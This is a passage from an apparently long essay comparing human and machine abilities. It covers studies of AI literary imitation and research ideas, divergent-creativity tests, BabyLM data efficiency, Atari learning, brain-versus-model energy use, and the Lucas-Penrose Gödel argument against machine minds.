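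Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated members of the public each compared a human passage with a machine passage, without knowing which was which. They chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The trained writers never judged their own work.

At first the models had only instructions and some examples. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of individual authors, 30 in all, and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage. The first column of percentages is calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

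| Readers | Judging | Models with instructions only | GPT-4o trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General public | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General public | Quality | 57% | 70% |

The extra training changed the trained writers' verdict. It removed some of the habits that had put them off, such as clichés, and typically cost only $81 per author, including generating the text. A program for detecting AI text had caught 97% of the earlier passages but caught only 3% of the new ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal, and adds that preferring the machine's writing shook some of the expert writers' confidence in their own taste.

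This is strong evidence that a machine can write a short literary passage as well as a trained writer. It is weaker evidence of originality, because the task was to imitate someone and the researchers specified the content. Rushdie and the other authors didn't take part, so the machine was compared with promising professionals rather than the best writers. The result also doesn't show that a machine can write a good novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models of the time couldn't keep a long story coherent on their own, though they expected this to change.

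### Research ideas before and after the work

Research ideas are a better test of usefulness because they can sound original and still lead nowhere. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) wrote ideas for projects in their field or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The machine was a program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that looked up earlier papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and picked the best by comparing them in pairs.

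The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the experts'. At that stage, the machine seemed to have outperformed the experts at an important part of science.

Then researchers tried the ideas out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes how 43 experts each carried out one idea, assigned at random, and other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing whose idea it had been. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average ratings:

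| Rating | Machine ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The machine ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the ratings. 43 projects are too few to conclude that the human ideas were better. But the machine ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference was statistically significant on all four ratings, so reviewers had overrated the machine ideas at the start.

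Even the novelty rating fell, although the basic idea was the same. The reviewers had presumably given credit for ideas that sounded new, and a finished project made it easier to judge how new they were. Any test that evaluates only proposals is therefore likely to overstate machines' creativity. This includes the brick test, in which nobody has to try the proposed uses.

### Do the tests only measure skill with words?

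LLMs have read more text than any person, which may give them an advantage unrelated to creativity on a test that asks for unusual words. *Frequently asked questions*, on the website of the Divergent Association Task, says that the test measures "only a sliver" of creativity and partly measures verbal ability. It also warns that people can raise their scores by choosing very rare words.

A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do quite well on a test that asks for unrelated nouns, since most nouns have little to do with each other. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses such a program for comparison, along with one designed around the scoring method. Neither is creative in any ordinary sense. People with high scores tend to be more creative in other ways, but the same may not be true of machines.

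Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues have a partial reply. When they asked the models for ten words without asking for different ones, every model scored much lower, which suggests the models had been following the instructions and not just listing words that happened to be unrelated. But this shows only that the models can produce variety on request. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* reports that, for single-word answers, distance scores matched people's ratings of novelty almost perfectly but their ratings of creativity only moderately.

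Scoring usefulness also changes which machines look best. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used a version of the word test that also scores whether the answers are appropriate. Smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers.

The objection to word tests seems right, but it weakens the case for a human lead as much as the case for machine creativity.

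If a high score doesn't show that a machine is creative, then the higher scores of the top tenth of people don't show that they are more creative than machines. Comparisons of finished work are better evidence, and so are tests that rely less on words. Huang and colleagues describe one such test, in which people and ChatGPT-4 interpreted ambiguous figures. The model's interpretations were more varied on average, but raters found the human ones more creative, and the best people beat the model's best answers in both variety and creativity.

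Some critics argue that an LLM can't be creative because it has no intentions or body and doesn't consciously judge its own ideas. Like Denning's point about feelings, these arguments are about things a test couldn't score.

### The same microscope again and again

A machine can also score well on each attempt while giving nearly the same answer every time. In the 100,000-person study, 70% of GPT-4's lists included the word "microscope" and 60% included "elephant". More than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists included "ocean". The most common word among people, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of their lists.

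LLM-written stories have the same problem. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes how LLMs tend to reuse common elements from their training data, so one story may seem creative, but a collection of them is very uniform. This is not surprising, because developers first train an LLM to predict likely text, and the most likely continuation is rarely the most original.

One reply is that the comparison is unequal, because the human lists came from 100,000 different people and GPT-4's came from one model that couldn't remember its earlier answers. A person who forgot each attempt before starting the next would probably repeat some words too. GPT-4 also repeated words less often and scored higher as the researchers raised its temperature.

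This reply works if the question is whether one machine can match one person on one occasion, but less well if it is whether machines could replace the variety of ideas a whole society produces. The brick test scores originality by how rare an answer is among all the answers collected. If most of those answers came from the same model, the ideas it produces most often would stop counting as original.

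### Is the remaining human lead permanent?

The most creative people still outperform models, but their lead does not look like a permanent limit on machines. Models have passed the average person on the word test, and nothing suggests that the most creative tenth have a different kind of ability from everyone else. In the writing experiment, a small amount of extra model training was enough to reverse the trained writers' preference, which shows that a lead can disappear quickly.

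Still, making models bigger may not be enough to close the gap. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues gave the word test to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, 2026). Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models were estimates, since neither company publishes them. In the 100,000-person study, newer versions of GPT-4 also didn't consistently beat older ones.

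The low scores may partly reflect what companies want from a chatbot. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training models to be more helpful also makes their answers more appropriate and less novel. If so, a company that wanted originality could train for it.

The evidence is also out of date. The writing and research-idea studies used models from 2024, and none of these comparisons included GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of September 2026. Machines have since produced new mathematical results, which the section on mathematics covers.

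A defender of Lovelace could still argue that machines will never achieve the rarest kind of creativity, which changes the rules of a field instead of working within them, as the first abstract painters did. Huang and colleagues see almost no evidence of this in current LLMs. But hardly any people achieve it either, and critics may take decades to agree that someone has, so a fair comparison would take a very long time.

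## Learning from little data and running on little energy

Most of the comparisons so far measure how well people and machines do a task, but not the resources they use to learn and do it. We can turn any ability into a new measure by dividing the score by the number of words, hours of practice or amount of energy it took. A machine can then outscore people but have a worse ratio, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, where it needed fewer moves than people but cost far more.

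A child learns to talk from everyday speech, and an adult's brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. So efficiency with data and energy is one of the more plausible areas where humans might keep a lasting lead.

### How many words a child needs

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while LLMs typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). A hundred million words is close to what a person might hear in their first 13 years (The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*). Leading models are trained on more than a trillion words, which would take a person 130,000 years to hear at that rate. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on over 15 trillion *tokens* (words and pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words.

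These figures overstate the gap, because the trained model has also learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages. A fairer test is to train a machine on the same number of words as a child encounters and measure how much it learns.

Children also learn from what they see. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that by the age of four a child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, at least as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. But children born blind learn to talk at about the same age, so visual data is probably not the main reason children need fewer words than LLMs. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, attributes the children's advantage to how they learn, not how much information they get. A child can point at something and hear its name, whereas an LLM in training is just given the next piece of text.

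### The BabyLM competition

Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child encounters. The main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. For the 2025 contest, the organisers supplied a collection that included 29 million words of speech to children and 26 million from children's stories. They also limited training in the larger track to ten passes through 100 million words, or a billion words in total, because no child hears everything dozens of times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

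One of the tests, BLiMP, covers grammar. Given a pair of sentences such as "The cats near the door are asleep" and "The cats near the door is asleep", the model should treat the first as more probable. Another, EWoK, covers basic knowledge of the world. For example, if a door is in front of Mia and she turns left, the door is now on her right. Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

In 2025 some of the small models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar. On world knowledge they scored barely above 50%, and on GLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, all of them scored below people. In the 100-million-word track, nobody beat the organisers' baseline, the previous year's winner. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a reply breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance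 by being irrelevant.

For 2026 the organisers added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). In May the best English grammar score in that track was 80.75% (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026), while an individual person agrees with the test's answers about 89% of the time. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) was written, the best world-knowledge score in the 100-million-word English track was 59.5%, compared with about 95% for people.

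Machines trained on only as many words as a child encounters learn a good deal of grammar but very little about the world. This is the clearest human lead in any of the comparisons so far, but the contest is weak evidence about what machines could achieve, because it is a small academic competition with only 15 participants in 2025. Large companies have had little reason to train on less text while they could still get more. That may change, since Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

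### One look at a new letter

People can also learn some things from a single example. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one character from an unfamiliar alphabet, then asked them to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, a program the researchers had written 3.3%, and a standard neural network about 13.5%.

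The program treated a character as a series of pen strokes and looked for the strokes most likely to have produced the picture. It had learned from 30 other alphabets how people usually form and combine strokes. A machine therefore at least matched people at this task over ten years ago, though its designers had built in the knowledge that characters are made of strokes. The people also had an advantage, because they had spent years reading and writing.

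### Two hours of Atari

The best-known test of learning from little practice uses 26 old Atari video games. A program gets 100,000 moves to learn each one, equivalent to just under two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) gives the usual way of scoring a game:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If random button-pressing earns 200 points, a person earns 1,200 and the program earns 700, the program gets 500/1,000, or 50%. The human scores come from professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours. The median is taken over games, not people, so a median of 100% means that the program at least matched the testers on half the games.

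Early programs needed far more practice. The table converts their frames of play into time at Atari's 60 frames per second.

| Program | Play per game | Result against the testers |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 38 days | Over 75% of their score on 29 of 49 games |
| Agent57 (2020) | 41 years | Ahead on all 57 games |
| A faster successor to Agent57 (2022) | 75 days | Ahead on all 57 games |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | Median slightly above 100% on 26 games |
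| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | Middle half of results averaged at least 100% on 26 games |

The figures for the second and third programs are from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, reports that no program had yet matched the testers on all 26 games without much more than two hours of play. Newer programs do not always do better. The ones compared in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) had medians between 13% and 58%.

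The testers are also a low baseline. The median world record is 4,400% on the same scale (*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, 2021), though the record holders had presumably practised for much longer than two hours.

In another respect the test puts machines at a disadvantage, because the programs usually start with no knowledge, while a person already knows that ladders are for climbing and that spikes are dangerous. When Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple game and removed other familiar cues in a 2018 study, the time people took to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

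The machines made up for their lack of knowledge with computation. One of the 2025 programs needed less practice but used more energy. It took 17 hours on a graphics card to learn from two hours of *Breakout*. The card is rated at 350 watts, so training could use up to about 6,000 watt-hours, while a human brain uses 40 in two hours of play.

### A brain against a chatbot

A 20-watt brain uses one watt-hour (Wh) every three minutes, so we can convert a model's energy use into minutes of brain activity. The energy figures below are estimates from the *TokWatt* database (2026).

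| Job | Model's energy | A brain could run for |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Longer chat answer | 2.3 Wh | 7 minutes |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| Task delegated to an AI agent | 150 Wh | 7½ hours |

The last column is a break-even time. If a person can do the job faster than that, their brain uses less energy than the machine. Someone who knows the capital of Mongolia can name it in two seconds, using about 0.01 Wh, far less than any chatbot in the table. But someone who types a 200-word explanation at 40 words a minute needs five minutes and 1.7 Wh, five times as much as the short chat answer.

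These are only typical values. Estimates for a reasoning answer range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, so the break-even time ranges from 3 to 100 minutes. The agent figure rests on a single estimate. Energy use also varies by model and setting. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that turning on a model's reasoning mode raised its energy use about 3.7 times, and that some models used up to 27 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well.

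Machines probably already use less energy than human brains to produce ordinary text. *More than MACs* (2025) calculates that a brain uses about 6 joules per word at normal talking speed. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured 0.15 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model, when its chip was handling as many requests at once as it could. At two tokens per word, the model uses a twentieth of the brain's energy. But when the same model had to reason through problems, each response took 23 times as much energy, mainly because the responses were much longer.

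*More than MACs* argues that the energy a speaker's brain spends on seeing, balancing and keeping the body alive belongs in the total, because these processes aren't optional. That is reasonable for measuring the energy a person needs to produce a sentence, but less so for measuring how efficiently the brain handles language, since a language model does none of those other jobs.

### Childhood, sleep and training

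The comparison changes again if we count the time each side spends not answering questions. The brain of a person who works 2,000 hours a year runs for more than four hours for every hour worked. We would also have to spread about 20 years of upbringing over a career of, say, 40 years.

A model has idle time too, because companies keep spare machines running. In 2025 Google put this at about a tenth of the energy for a typical request to its Gemini chatbot. Training is the larger item. Meta reported almost 31 million hours of chip time for the largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. If that model gave 100 billion answers, each answer's share would be about 0.22 Wh. (ChatGPT was receiving some 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a popular model could reach that number in six weeks.)

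Here is the sum for a question that takes a person five minutes, assuming that the *TokWatt* figures leave out idle machines and that Meta's training run is typical:

| What is counted | Person's brain | Short model answer | Reasoning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the time spent answering | 1.7 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 4.7 Wh |
| Idle time as well | 7.3 Wh | 0.37 Wh | 5.2 Wh |
| Upbringing or training as well | 11 Wh | 0.59 Wh | 5.4 Wh |

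The person uses less energy than the reasoning model on the first line and more on the other two. Counting the whole body, at about 100 watts, would make the person's figures five times as high. But if the model gave only a million answers before being retired, training would add over 21,000 Wh to each one, and the person would use far less energy than the model. A much larger training run would have a similar effect.

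The energy it takes to raise a person depends on what we include. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, so Meta's training run used as much energy as some 6,000 brains do in that time. But the average American uses energy at a rate of roughly 9,000 watts once heating, transport and industry are included. On that basis, the training run used as much energy as raising about 14 Americans.

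The first line is the right one for deciding whether an existing person or an existing model should answer, because the energy already spent producing them doesn't affect that choice. The last line is better for comparing the energy needed to produce each from scratch, although people have other reasons for raising children than getting questions answered.

Where humans still lead, their lead is also shrinking. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third every year, while the brain's power use stays at 20 watts. So far, developers have used much of the saving to run more computation for each answer, which is why reasoning models still use so much energy per answer.

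### Does evolution count as training?

A defender of machines can argue that a newborn's brain has already been trained by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Tenenbaum says that people are "intelligent from the start" and that today's AI starts "very dumb". If evolution counts as a source of training data, the child's 100 million words are only the last part of a huge training set.

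But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, and a large language model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Evolution's contribution therefore looks more like designing a learning method than training a finished model. Engineers have also spent decades testing designs for neural networks, and nobody counts those failed experiments as part of the text an LLM learns from.

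It seems fairer to leave out the searches done by evolution and by engineers, and compare only the learning methods, starting from birth or from an untrained network. With so little data, the learner's built-in assumptions largely determine what it learns, as *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out about the BabyLM models. A child may therefore be ahead because evolution found better assumptions, which engineers could also find.

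Pretraining raises the same problem for each new task. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it was worse at translating from Kalamang. It learned almost as efficiently as the person if we count only the new material, but far less efficiently if we count everything each of them had ever read.

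Both counts are useful. An employer who wants someone to learn a new job cares about the first, since the pretraining is already paid for and serves millions of other tasks. The second is a better measure of how good the learning method is. Pretraining also matters because LLMs seem unable to learn from a few examples without it. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the mechanism for such learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 20 to 40 childhoods' worth of words.

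Competitions have to settle such questions with rules, and those rules can leave out some of the data a program depends on. The programs in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learned from other game data before their two hours of Atari began. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe using an LLM to summarise and translate the training text for their BabyLM entry, which led the multilingual track when they submitted it. The entry kept to the word limit, but the LLM had been trained on far more text than any child encounters.

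### Would physics or theory stop a machine?

Physics does set a minimum price for computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

*kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At this limit, 20 watts could erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

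Landauer's limit applies to brains and chips alike, and both use far more energy than it requires. Estimates of how many signals cross the brain's connections go up to about 10¹⁵ a second, and at that rate each signal uses about seven million times the limit. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second at up to 700 watts, or over 200 million times the limit per operation. The two figures are hard to compare because neither a signal nor an operation is the same as one erased bit, but they show that machines can become much more efficient before reaching the limit.

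Learning from data also has a theoretical bound. The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues call AIXI, predicts using Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that might be producing what it observes, gives each program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and then drops any program that makes a wrong prediction.

A simple case shows why this is so efficient. Suppose the data are a string of zeros and ones from a fixed rule, and the learner always predicts whichever digit has more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, and the true program, with weight 2⁻ⁿ, is never eliminated. So the learner can make at most *n* mistakes, however long the string is, which means at most 100 for a rule that fits into a 100-bit program.

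There is a limit to how few prediction mistakes any learner can make on average across all computable environments. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, this limit applies to people too, and there is no evidence that people are close to it. Because the limit is an average, a learner with the right built-in assumptions can do better on one kind of data, as children perhaps do on human language.

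The bound also doesn't cover energy. No program can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the simple ways of approximating it need rapidly growing amounts of computation. Someone who expects humans to keep their lead could therefore claim that no machine will ever learn a language from as few words as a child hears while using as little power as a brain. This combination is a much better candidate for a lasting human lead than data or energy alone, since machines have often reduced the data they need by using more energy. But a brain is a physical object that does both, so no law of nature forbids the combination. Defending the claim would require a reason why only a brain that grew in a person could do it.

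Part of the brain's advantage may come from its hardware. Genewein and colleagues accept that analog computation, which uses continuously varying quantities instead of zeros and ones, could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital. Engineers are building brain-like chips, but these have not yet matched the brain's efficiency. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts, while the brain runs about 86 billion neurons on 20 watts. Hala Point therefore uses up to roughly 10,000 times as much power per neuron, although its neurons are simpler and can run faster. An analog or brain-like computer would still be a machine, so if one ever matched the brain's efficiency, the claim of a permanent limit would fail even if digital chips never matched it.

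## Mathematical insight and Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can recognise the truth of mathematical statements that a machine could never establish, no matter how much time and energy it had. This is a stronger claim than saying people will stay more efficient than machines, since a less efficient machine could still do the same work with more time or energy. Their argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, so it doesn't depend on how well any particular machine performs.

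### What Gödel proved

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them mechanically. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, meaning the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. For each such system, there is an arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

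Call the system F. Gödel's statement takes three steps to build:

1. Give every formula a number. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. We can use the codes as powers of the first few primes, so "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. Whole proofs get numbers in a similar way.
2. Turn claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "*p* is the number of a proof of formula *n*" describes a relation between two whole numbers, like "*p* is divisible by *n*" but far more complicated. F can therefore express the claim that formula *n* has no proof in F.
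3. Make a formula refer to itself. In English, we could take the phrase "has no proof when it follows its own quotation" and write it after its own quotation. The result is: "Has no proof when it follows its own quotation" has no proof when it follows its own quotation. It describes a certain sentence as having no proof, and that sentence is itself. Gödel did the same with numbers instead of quotation marks.

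The result is a formula, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

Suppose F could prove G. Then F could also prove that this proof exists, which is the negation of G. F would then prove both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

This reasoning can be carried out within F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem, and most of the dispute about Lucas's argument concerns it.

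### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
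4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

If this is right, nobody can build a machine with all of a person's mental abilities, even in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that the argument would refute the influential theory that the mind is a computer.

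An obvious response is to give the machine its Gödel sentence as a new axiom. Lucas replied that the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system, which has a new Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to add such sentences automatically doesn't avoid this, because it would have to add them by some finite rule, and the system that includes the rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas concluded that however the machine is extended, the mind can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

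A person may not always be able to outdo the latest system, because doing so requires knowing that the system is still consistent. The rules for extending it become more and more complicated, and at some point nobody may be able to tell whether a rule will keep it consistent.

Turing had already discussed this kind of argument in 1950. He wrote that nobody had proved that the human intellect was free of the same limitations. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they shouldn't be too pleased when a machine fails. A person who succeeded where a machine failed would also have beaten only that particular machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

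Lucas answered that he wasn't asking whether minds or machines were superior, only whether they were the same. He agreed that machines were better than people in some respects, and that the question on which they failed was "rather niggling, even trivial". This reply may save his argument about the nature of the mind, but it weakens the argument as a limit claim. He gives each machine its own question, which some other machine could answer, whereas a limit claim needs a single ability that no machine has. (A later section discusses this difference.)

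### Who knows that the system is consistent?

Step 3 has attracted the most criticism. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional as well. A person does better than the machine only if the person also knows that F is consistent.

We have good reasons to think that some formal systems never lead to a contradiction. The usual axioms of arithmetic, for example, seem plainly true of the whole numbers, and true statements can't contradict each other. But a system that matched everything a human mathematician can do might have enough rules to fill a library, and nobody could tell by reading them that they would never lead to a contradiction.

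Experts have also been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years reducing arithmetic to logic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in his axioms in 1902. Alonzo Church published a new system of logic in 1932, and three years later two of his students showed that it was inconsistent.

Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem wouldn't give people any advantage over it. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them. He argued that if we were inconsistent machines, we would be willing to assert anything, which we aren't.

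This is a good answer to the idea that people are hopelessly inconsistent, but it doesn't exclude a contradiction so remote that nobody has come across it. Lucas considered this, and said that we would give up the faulty axioms if we found such a contradiction. No doubt we would, but our willingness to fix contradictions doesn't mean we know that there are none.

Lucas later found a better defence. He said he didn't have to establish the machine's consistency himself. Anyone who offers a machine as a model of a rational mind has to vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent machine would be a poor model. Lucas can then rely on that assurance and assert the Gödel sentence.

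But a believer in machine minds can claim that some machine matches Lucas without knowing which one. And if they tell both Lucas and the machine that the machine is consistent, the machine can derive its Gödel sentence too. Lucas would object that a machine with a new premise is a different machine, while a conscious mind can reflect on itself without gaining a new part. That may be true of consciousness, but Gödel didn't prove it.

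In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out that, by Gödel's theorem, a person can't all at once be a consistent machine, know exactly which machine they are, and be able to prove that this machine is consistent. We could still be machines whose program we will never fully understand, which wouldn't be very surprising.

### A sentence that Lucas can't assert

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suspected "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and offered his own sentence: "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas."

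The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, because Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Other people can assert it without contradiction, and so can a machine. By Lucas's reasoning, everyone else's mind would therefore have a power that his lacks.

Two of Lucas's defenders, J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman, replied that Lucas can still recognise that Whiteley's sentence is true, because he can see how it traps him. But recognising a truth is different from being able to assert it consistently, and Gödel's theorem shows only that the machine can't prove its sentence. Whiteley's example isn't arithmetic, so it doesn't exactly match Gödel's, but it shows that someone can be unable to assert a particular truth without being less intelligent than the people who can.

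### Penrose's stronger versions

Penrose took up the argument in 1989 and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he tried to address the possibility that we are machines too complicated for us to understand. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers finds two arguments in Penrose's book. Both use the idea of a *sound* system, one whose theorems are all true.

According to the first argument, if our mathematical reasoning were a sound system F, we could tell that F was sound. We would see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since we wouldn't rely on rules that seemed fundamentally dubious. We would then know that F's Gödel sentence was true, although F couldn't prove it.

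Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain and look nothing like a textbook of logic. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules could be as complicated as the brain. Similarly, nobody can tell whether all of an LLM's mathematical judgements are true by reading its billions of weights.

The second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version, it goes roughly like this:

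1. Suppose I know that my reasoning is F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound. The larger system F′, which adds the statement "I am F", must be sound too.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. Since I know that I am F, my reasoning is now F′, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. This is a contradiction, so my reasoning is not F.

Strictly, the argument shows only that I can't *know* that I am F. But even this would be remarkable, because brain scientists could then never find out which program we run. Chalmers thinks the argument avoids the obvious flaws in Lucas's argument.

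He places the problem in step 2, the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. Someone who is completely certain that they never believe a contradiction can consider a sentence H that means "I do not believe H" and reason as follows: "If I believed H, I would know that I believed it. But I would also believe what H means, that I don't believe it. I never believe contradictions, so I don't believe H." This conclusion is H itself, so they now believe H and have contradicted themselves.

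This reasoning doesn't assume that the person is a machine. A mind that no computer could imitate would face the same difficulty if it was certain of its own soundness. So Penrose can't simply blame the contradiction he reaches on the assumption that we are machines.

Penrose answered in 1996 that he claimed certainty only about a restricted class of mathematical statements, such as the statement that a given computation never ends. This blocks Chalmers's paradox as it stands, because H is about beliefs. But the second argument also uses the statement "I am F", which isn't in the restricted class. In 2018 the philosopher Peter Koellner tested the argument within a precise theory of truth and knowledge, and concluded that it failed there. Most logicians and philosophers who have written about these arguments reject them, although they disagree about which step is wrong.

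### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no person could ever solve.

He reasoned that if one machine could list everything people could ever prove about arithmetic, and all of it was true, the machine would have a Gödel sentence, which is true but not on the list. No person could ever prove that sentence. Mathematicians can restate such a sentence as the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

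Gödel favoured the first possibility because he thought that humans could in principle use reason to answer any question they could ask, but he knew he hadn't proved it. In both possibilities, "the human mind" means an idealised mind that has unlimited time and paper and never makes a mistake, so we can't infer from the conclusion how an actual mathematician would perform against an actual machine.

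### What would a test show?

Suppose Lucas were right and we wanted to measure the difference between a person and a machine. We could give both of them the machine's program and ask whether its Gödel sentence is true. The person may have no way of knowing unless we also say whether the program is consistent, but then the question becomes easy for both.

An LLM can also answer "true". Gödel's theorem restricts what a consistent system can prove, but neither LLMs nor people are restricted to saying what they can prove. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent. He added that the theorems don't determine how much intelligence a machine can show if it isn't meant to be infallible.

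A more general problem is that any test has a finite number of questions, so some program could answer them all correctly just by storing the answers. No test result, however one-sided, could therefore prove that people can do something no machine could. But a human lead that lasted for centuries, on one new set of questions after another, would still be good evidence.

Penrose did offer one example with a clear result. In *Shadows of the Mind* he describes a chess position in which Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, had a secure draw behind a wall of pawns. It captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall, and it lost. A fairly weak player would have known to leave the rook alone. Penrose attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding, but that didn't prevent Deep Blue from beating the world champion three years after the book was published.

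### The halting problem for small machines

A better place to look for the difference is a problem that computers provably can't solve in general. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, acknowledges that Turing's 1936 theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to Turing machines, but he preferred Gödel's because it raises questions about truth.

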